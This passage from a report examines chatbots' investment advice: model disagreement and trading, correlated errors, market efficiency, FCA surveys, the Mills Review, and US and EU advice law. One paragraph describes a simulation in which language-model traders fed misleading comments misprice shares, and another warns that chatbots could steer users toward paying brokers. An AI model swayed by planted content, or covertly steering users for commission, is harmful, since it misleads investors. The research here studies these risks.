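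One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. Over a one-day horizon, ChatGPT and Gemini rated this as bad news and the other four chatbots rated it as good. ChatGPT and Copilot gave opposite ratings even though both ran on OpenAI's models. Over a one-month horizon, ChatGPT and Gemini switched to good, Mistral switched to bad, and the other three answered "unknown".

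The disagreement seems to affect trading. When the models' disagreement about a company's news was one standard deviation greater, abnormal trading volume was 4.64% higher the next day. Private investors both bought and sold more, with little change in the balance between the two, which is the opposite of herding. The share's return over the rest of the week was also 0.12% lower. Cheng, Hu and Li attribute this to disagreement pushing the price too high at first, because optimists can always buy a share while pessimists often can't bet against it. The link between disagreement and returns was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that the models' disagreement had been reaching investors.

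Disagreement limits herding if investors spread themselves across chatbots that make different mistakes. In 2025, chatbot use was concentrated. Cheng, Hu and Li cite American market shares of 59.7% for ChatGPT, 14.4% for Copilot, 13.5% for Gemini, 6.2% for Perplexity and 3.2% for Claude. Two random users therefore had about a 40% chance of using the same one. Suppose each chatbot gave all its users the same valuation of Brindle, typically wrong by $10, and the chatbots' mistakes were unrelated. The average valuation across users would still typically be off by about $6.30 (√0.40 × 10). The real figure would be lower, because the same chatbot's answers also vary, as GPT-4o's did in the South Korean pension experiment.

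Models can also disagree on many headlines and still share part of their errors. Ross, So and colleagues had seven models trade in 64 invented situations and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and fair value. The remainders were so similar across models that averaging any number of models would have cut the variance from 0.021 to no lower than 0.010. The similarity was greater between more capable models, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. This is an early result from only seven models, but it suggests that the disagreement Cheng, Hu and Li found among models from 2023 and 2024 may shrink.

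Using different chatbots helps least when they all rely on the same misleading source. In simulated markets, Ross, So and colleagues found that prices followed a share's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. They then gave every model the same eight comments each round, all of which claimed that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This was a severe test, because the comments told the models to trade on the lower value. Each market also contained only one kind of model, so the simulation doesn't show how much a mixture would have helped. The audits found that different chatbots recommend many of the same large technology companies, so their disagreement about headlines doesn't protect investors who ask which shares to buy.

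### Efficiency and investors' own returns

Several studies suggest that chatbots improve market efficiency, meaning how quickly and accurately prices reflect information. Cheng, Lin and Zhao report a long-run improvement, and *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found that price moves were more likely to continue in the same direction during ChatGPT outages, a sign that news was taking longer to reach prices. Companies with more exposure to ChatGPT also had larger gains in efficiency after its launch, but these peaked after about 10.5 months, around October 2023. In the paper's model, the peak occurs because early users bring new information into prices, while later ones mostly add to the same mistakes. A single peak could have other causes, but Lee quotes Cheng Qiang, one of the three researchers behind the eight-outage study, as saying similarly that the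 gains he found came from relatively few users and might not last if everyone relied on one tool.

The harms are less certain. Xiaoxue He's results on volatility and liquidity count as harms if calm markets don't explain them. Cheng, Hu and Li found that when models disagreed about a large company's earnings announcement, its share price reacted more slowly that day. The evidence on bid-ask spreads conflicts. Spreads narrowed during ChatGPT outages in the United States, but *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that they widened in Italy after the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in March 2023.

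None of these studies measures how much money individual investors lost by following a chatbot. The price recoveries after heavy selling imply that some people sold too cheaply, but identifying them, or whether they had used ChatGPT, would require account records. The evidence here on returns is neutral or favourable. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than those that didn't, while other kinds of fund gained nothing. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that private investors' trading became more profitable relative to institutions', though they could still have lost money.

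Italy's ban on ChatGPT provides the closest thing to a test on investors' own portfolios. According to Xiaoxue He's summary of a 2025 study by Even-Tov and colleagues, when investors lost access to ChatGPT, their holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, but their abnormal performance didn't change. ChatGPT had apparently helped them diversify but not choose better shares.

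## Surveys, reported losses and legal protection

Trading data suggest that investors rely on chatbots, but don't show how many do or what they expect to happen if the advice turns out badly. Surveys can help answer these questions. Some of the most recent come from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates investment firms and advisers, has been considering how to deal with general-purpose chatbots.

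### How many people ask, and what they believe

On 24 July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. More people trusted AI tools (56%) than television and radio (47%), the press (46%) or social media influencers (29%). Two-thirds expected to rely on AI more over the next year.

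Their beliefs about the risks were a mixture of right and wrong:

| Belief | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| Users need to check the sources an AI tool refers to | 86% |
| AI can give inaccurate information | 73% |
| AI-generated financial information is regulated (false) | 44% |
| It is fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone | 38% |
| An official scheme would compensate them if AI advice went wrong (false) | 32% |

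If these percentages all refer to the same group, at least 11% of respondents knew that AI makes mistakes and still thought it fine to decide on AI output alone (73 + 38 − 100). Some of them may only have meant that investors are free to take the risk. The 86% figure is weak evidence that people check sources, because agreeing that one should is much easier than checking an annual report.

The survey excluded older people and those with no interest in investing, so its figures don't describe the whole population. The FCA also commissioned a survey of 5,026 users of retail financial services in April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), one question described a general-purpose AI tool giving advice about investment options, and only 40% correctly said that there would be no formal route to recourse. Professional Adviser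 (2026), a trade publication, describes the 40% as a share of people who use AI for advice, but EconoTimes' version is probably more reliable because it gives more detail about the question.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an inquiry into AI and retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, reports that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, less than half the 56% in the July survey. The July respondents were younger and more interested in investing, and the questions may have differed too, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that trust doubled between the surveys.

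The research firm STRAT7 surveyed 1,000 UK adults and found that 55% had used "AI-powered platforms" for financial guidance in the past year, according to City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice*. Guidance can include help with a budget or a mortgage, so the proportion who ask a chatbot which shares to buy is probably much lower. Most people, 81%, also used banks' websites.

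### A loss of more than $100

A 2025 survey by Pearl.com comes closest to measuring harm, with 19% reporting that they lost more than $100 after following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl sells access to human experts, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Even without that interest, the survey would be hard to interpret because it relies on self-reported losses and doesn't compare them with losses among people who didn't use AI.

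Suppose 1,000 people each put $2,500 into a broad index fund because a chatbot recommended it, and the market then falls by 5%. Each loses $125 and could truthfully report losing more than $100 after following the advice. The advice may still have been sound, and many people who never used a chatbot would have lost the same amount. Bad advice can also be followed by a gain. Someone who paid $40 for a Brindle share worth $31.20, and then saw the price rise to $44, would report a gain.

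A survey would be more useful if researchers put the same question to people who chose their own investments or paid an adviser. They could also ask respondents how much they had invested, whether they had sold, and how closely they had followed the advice, since savers in the South Korean pension experiment typically moved only about halfway towards a recommendation. Matching saved conversations with account records would be better still, because researchers could see what the chatbot had recommended and compare the result with a suitable index.

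Complaints and court filings are a poor guide to how often people lose money by following a chatbot's advice. British users have no formal complaints route for a general chatbot's investment tips, so the usual complaint statistics would miss most of these losses. A lawsuit over a few hundred pounds would rarely be worth its cost, and the claimant would also have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the loss. A short list of cases would therefore not show that losses are rare. Neither the surveys nor the trading studies show how many people lost money because a chatbot's advice was bad.

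### Harms that are easy and hard to see

Losses from concentrated holdings are the easiest to see after prices fall, but in a good year the same holdings would look like excellent advice. In the STRAT7 survey, the average AI user had invested about £2,350. If that money were in the typical portfolio a chatbot suggests for beating the market, a 40% fall in semiconductor shares would cost the user about £384.

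Missed gains don't appear on any account statement. A saver who leaves £10,000 in an account paying 1% will have about £12,200 after 20 years. At 5%, a plausible but uncertain return on shares, they would have about £26,500. A chatbot that talked a young saver out of shares could therefore do more damage than one that recommended a bad stock, and the saver would probably never describe it as a loss. Chatbots could also help people avoid missing these gains. Mills puts the amount in low-interest accounts in Britain at £300 billion, and in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.2's advice led almost everyone to own shares. Counting only the losses of people who followed a chatbot would leave out that benefit.

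Tax and product errors can be costly even when the investment is good. In Britain, the capital gains a person can make each year without paying tax fell from £12,300 in 2022–23 to £3,000 in 2024–25. A model that answered from memory could easily give the old figure. Someone who relied on it in 2025–26 and sold shares at a gain of £12,300 would owe tax on £9,300, which is £2,232 at the higher rate of 24%. Some of that tax would have been due anyway on a gain this large, but selling half the shares in the following tax year would have used a second £3,000 allowance and saved £720. Unlike a growth forecast, the correct allowance can be looked up, and a current chatbot with web search would have a good chance of finding it.

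If an authorised adviser recommends something unsuitable, the client may be able to recover the money. A person who gets the same recommendation from a general chatbot will usually have to bear the loss. The 32% who expect compensation might therefore take risks they would otherwise avoid.

### Fraud is a separate problem

Fraudsters also use AI, and Mills expects deepfakes, invented identities and personalised deception to make fraud faster, cheaper and more persuasive. Unlike fraud, a chatbot's unfounded assumption of 6% growth for Brindle doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

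Fraud and bad valuations need different remedies. Banks and police can fight fraud, such as fake trading platforms, by verifying identities, blocking payments and pursuing offenders. Those measures would not correct a bad valuation, which calls for checking assumptions such as the growth rate. If a survey's only question is about "losing money because of AI", its results could easily include both kinds of loss.

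Mills warns that chatbot companies may start to earn money from referrals, paid placement or steering users towards particular products. If a broker paid for its funds to appear first, every sentence in the chatbot's answer might be true, but the choice of funds would still serve the broker. A reader could not detect this from the text, just as they could not detect a missing valuation.

### Who is answerable in Britain

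Mills explains that in Britain a firm needs the FCA's permission for certain activities, whether it is a bank, a technology company or "even a dentist". Recommending investments to a particular person is one of those activities. The FCA distinguishes this regulated advice, which takes account of someone's circumstances, from guidance, which gives general information without a direct recommendation.

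An authorised adviser has to find out about the client's finances and aims and recommend only what is suitable. Under a rule called the Consumer Duty, the firm must also act to deliver good outcomes for its customers, and named senior managers are accountable for the parts of the business they run. A client who has received unsuitable advice can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay compensation. A client who received suitable advice isn't owed compensation just because the market fell.

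The FCA says general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. A user could therefore have full protection when a model answers a question about Brindle in an authorised adviser's app, but none when the same model gives the same answer in a general chatbot.

Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors questions this boundary, arguing that the FCA's position "deserves serious scrutiny" (Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*), though he also acknowledges legal complications. Suppose a user gives a chatbot their age, salary and savings and asks whether to buy Brindle, and it replies, "Yes, for someone in your position." The user would take that as a personal recommendation, but whether it is one in law depends partly on whether the chatbot's provider is carrying on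 the business of giving investment advice, which Mills lists among the questions the FCA should examine.

The boundary may also leave a general chatbot with no regulatory duties, even when its service is more personal than a regulated firm's. Britain has a permission called targeted support, which lets regulated firms recommend investments to groups of consumers who have something in common, without giving full individual advice. As Mills points out, a general chatbot may draw on much more knowledge of the individual.

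A regulated firm cannot transfer its duties to an AI system. Mills cites the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, as saying that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue them. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers AI products that can take actions as well as answer questions. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises the FCA's message that the obligations stay with the business using these products and its senior managers.

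### The United States and the European Union

American and European law draw a similar line between personal advice and general comment. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people whose business is advising others about securities for compensation. These advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty, so they must act in their clients' best interest and disclose conflicts of interest. Brokers who recommend investments to private customers have a separate duty to act in the customer's best interest.

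The Act excludes publishers of genuine, regularly issued financial publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to newsletters whose publisher had lost his registration as an adviser, because their advice was not tailored to any client. A chatbot that gives everyone the same view of Brindle is somewhat like a newsletter, but it looks more like an adviser if it asks about the user's debts and retirement date. *Lowe* doesn't settle how a court should treat a product that can do both in one conversation. If the chatbot is free, it is also unclear whether anyone is paying for advice.

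The European Union's MiFID II directive defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about transactions in financial instruments. A firm that gives such advice must ask about the client's knowledge, finances, aims and ability to bear losses, and recommend only suitable products. The EU's AI Act adds little to these rules. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not investment advice.

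European and American regulators have mostly told firms that existing duties still apply when they use AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. A month later FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members that its rules apply to their use of language models. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in 2023 to require brokers and advisers to eliminate certain conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. All three measures concerned regulated firms, so none would have protected someone who asks ChatGPT which shares to buy.

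Investors elsewhere may also give up less protection than British investors do when they leave the regulated system. The American scheme for customers of failed brokers replaces missing cash and securities but doesn't compensate for bad advice. The EU's minimum standard for compensation schemes likewise covers money and securities that a failed firm cannot return.

### What the Mills Review recommended

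Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, published the review in July 2026 after receiving 140 written submissions. It concludes that the overall framework remains sound. Firms that responded wanted clearer explanations of the existing rules rather than different rules.

Mills describes five roles a person can have when using AI, ranging from operating it as a tool to only observing while it acts continuously within agreed limits. Someone who asks AI about Brindle and then decides whether to buy is in the middle, where AI recommends and the human chooses. According to the review, most of the existing framework is likely to work well up to that point and to come under more strain as AI starts to prepare or carry out transactions. The exception is the boundary of regulation, which is already under pressure because general chatbots influence decisions without making them.

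The first of its seven recommendations is therefore that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose language models that fall outside the FCA's remit. The review would take place within three to six months, by early January 2027. It would examine how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm may result. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to change the FCA's remit, or leave things as they are.

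For the longer term, Mills suggests the FCA should consider asking for more powers. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under regulation without making every provider obtain full authorisation. For example, a rule could require a chatbot to state clearly when its maker receives a commission, without treating the company as a financial adviser. Another option is to give the FCA direct powers under consumer law that now belong to the competition authority.

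The review recommends that any intervention depend on evidence, such as observed harm to consumers. This is sensible but hard to apply, because losses outside the regulated system leave few official records, and the FCA could wait a long time if nobody is collecting the evidence. Mills partly anticipates this by recommending continuous monitoring of how much people rely on AI and what harm follows. That monitoring would have to use surveys with comparison groups or access to account records to find losses, instead of counting complaints.

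### The FCA's response

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the response on 19 October 2026 in a speech called *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. EconoTimes reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu asked the providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline. According to Professional Adviser, Rusu said the FCA was not seeking to regulate the chatbots themselves because it wanted to clarify where the boundary already lies, "not simply to expand our remit".

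On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice that adds no new requirements. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, said the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)).

Disclaimers are cheap and quick to introduce, but their wording matters. In the July survey, 73% of respondents already knew that AI can be inaccurate, so most of them would learn nothing new from another warning that "AI can make mistakes". Far fewer understood their legal position. A sentence such as "If this advice loses you money, you cannot claim compensation" would address that misunderstanding. A disclaimer can correct a false belief about protection, but it does not change the recommendation itself,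 such as the risky portfolios that Winder and colleagues collected.

### New rules or the existing ones?

The argument for new rules is that the law should treat similar services alike. If a chatbot takes account of a person's finances and tells them what to buy, the user needs much the same protection as an adviser's client, whatever the provider calls the product. Regulated firms also have a competitive reason to want new rules, since they pay for suitability checks and complaints while a technology company doesn't. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, welcomes the proposal to reconsider the regulatory boundary, partly because it would help to keep competition fair. The firms' commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. New rules may also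 be easier to introduce before chatbot companies depend on income from commissions.

One argument for using existing rules is that many people have no adviser. Only 9% of UK consumers took regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024. If chatbot companies faced an adviser's full liabilities for giving personal answers, they might refuse to answer, leaving many users with social media or nothing. Those users would lose good advice as well as bad, such as GPT-5.2's recommendations of emergency funds and cheap index funds in the lifetime simulation. The FCA also says that principles focused on outcomes can adapt to a fast-changing technology better than detailed rules, and it plans no extra regulations for AI. General consumer law still applies to companies that sell chatbots, although it offers no specialist ombudsman for investment losses.

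Wider access is valuable only if the advice is good enough. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company, told International Adviser that the advice gap "will not be closed by giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot". Oxford Risk works in this field, so Davies has a stake in the matter. But the audits give his point some support, because the quality of the advice depended heavily on the question, and a beginner may not know which question to ask.

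The two sides are closer than they first appear, because a government could impose narrow duties without requiring a licence. Requiring clear statements about compensation and disclosure of payments would cost relatively little and would not force a chatbot to stop answering. Full suitability duties are harder to justify on the present evidence of harm, which is weak partly because nobody has measured the harm properly.

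Even full regulation would leave much of the valuation problem unsolved. A suitability rule requires an investment to fit the client. It might stop an adviser from putting a retired person's savings into a single kettle maker, and it would give the client someone to complain to. But Brindle could suit a young investor with a diversified portfolio and still be worth only $31.20.
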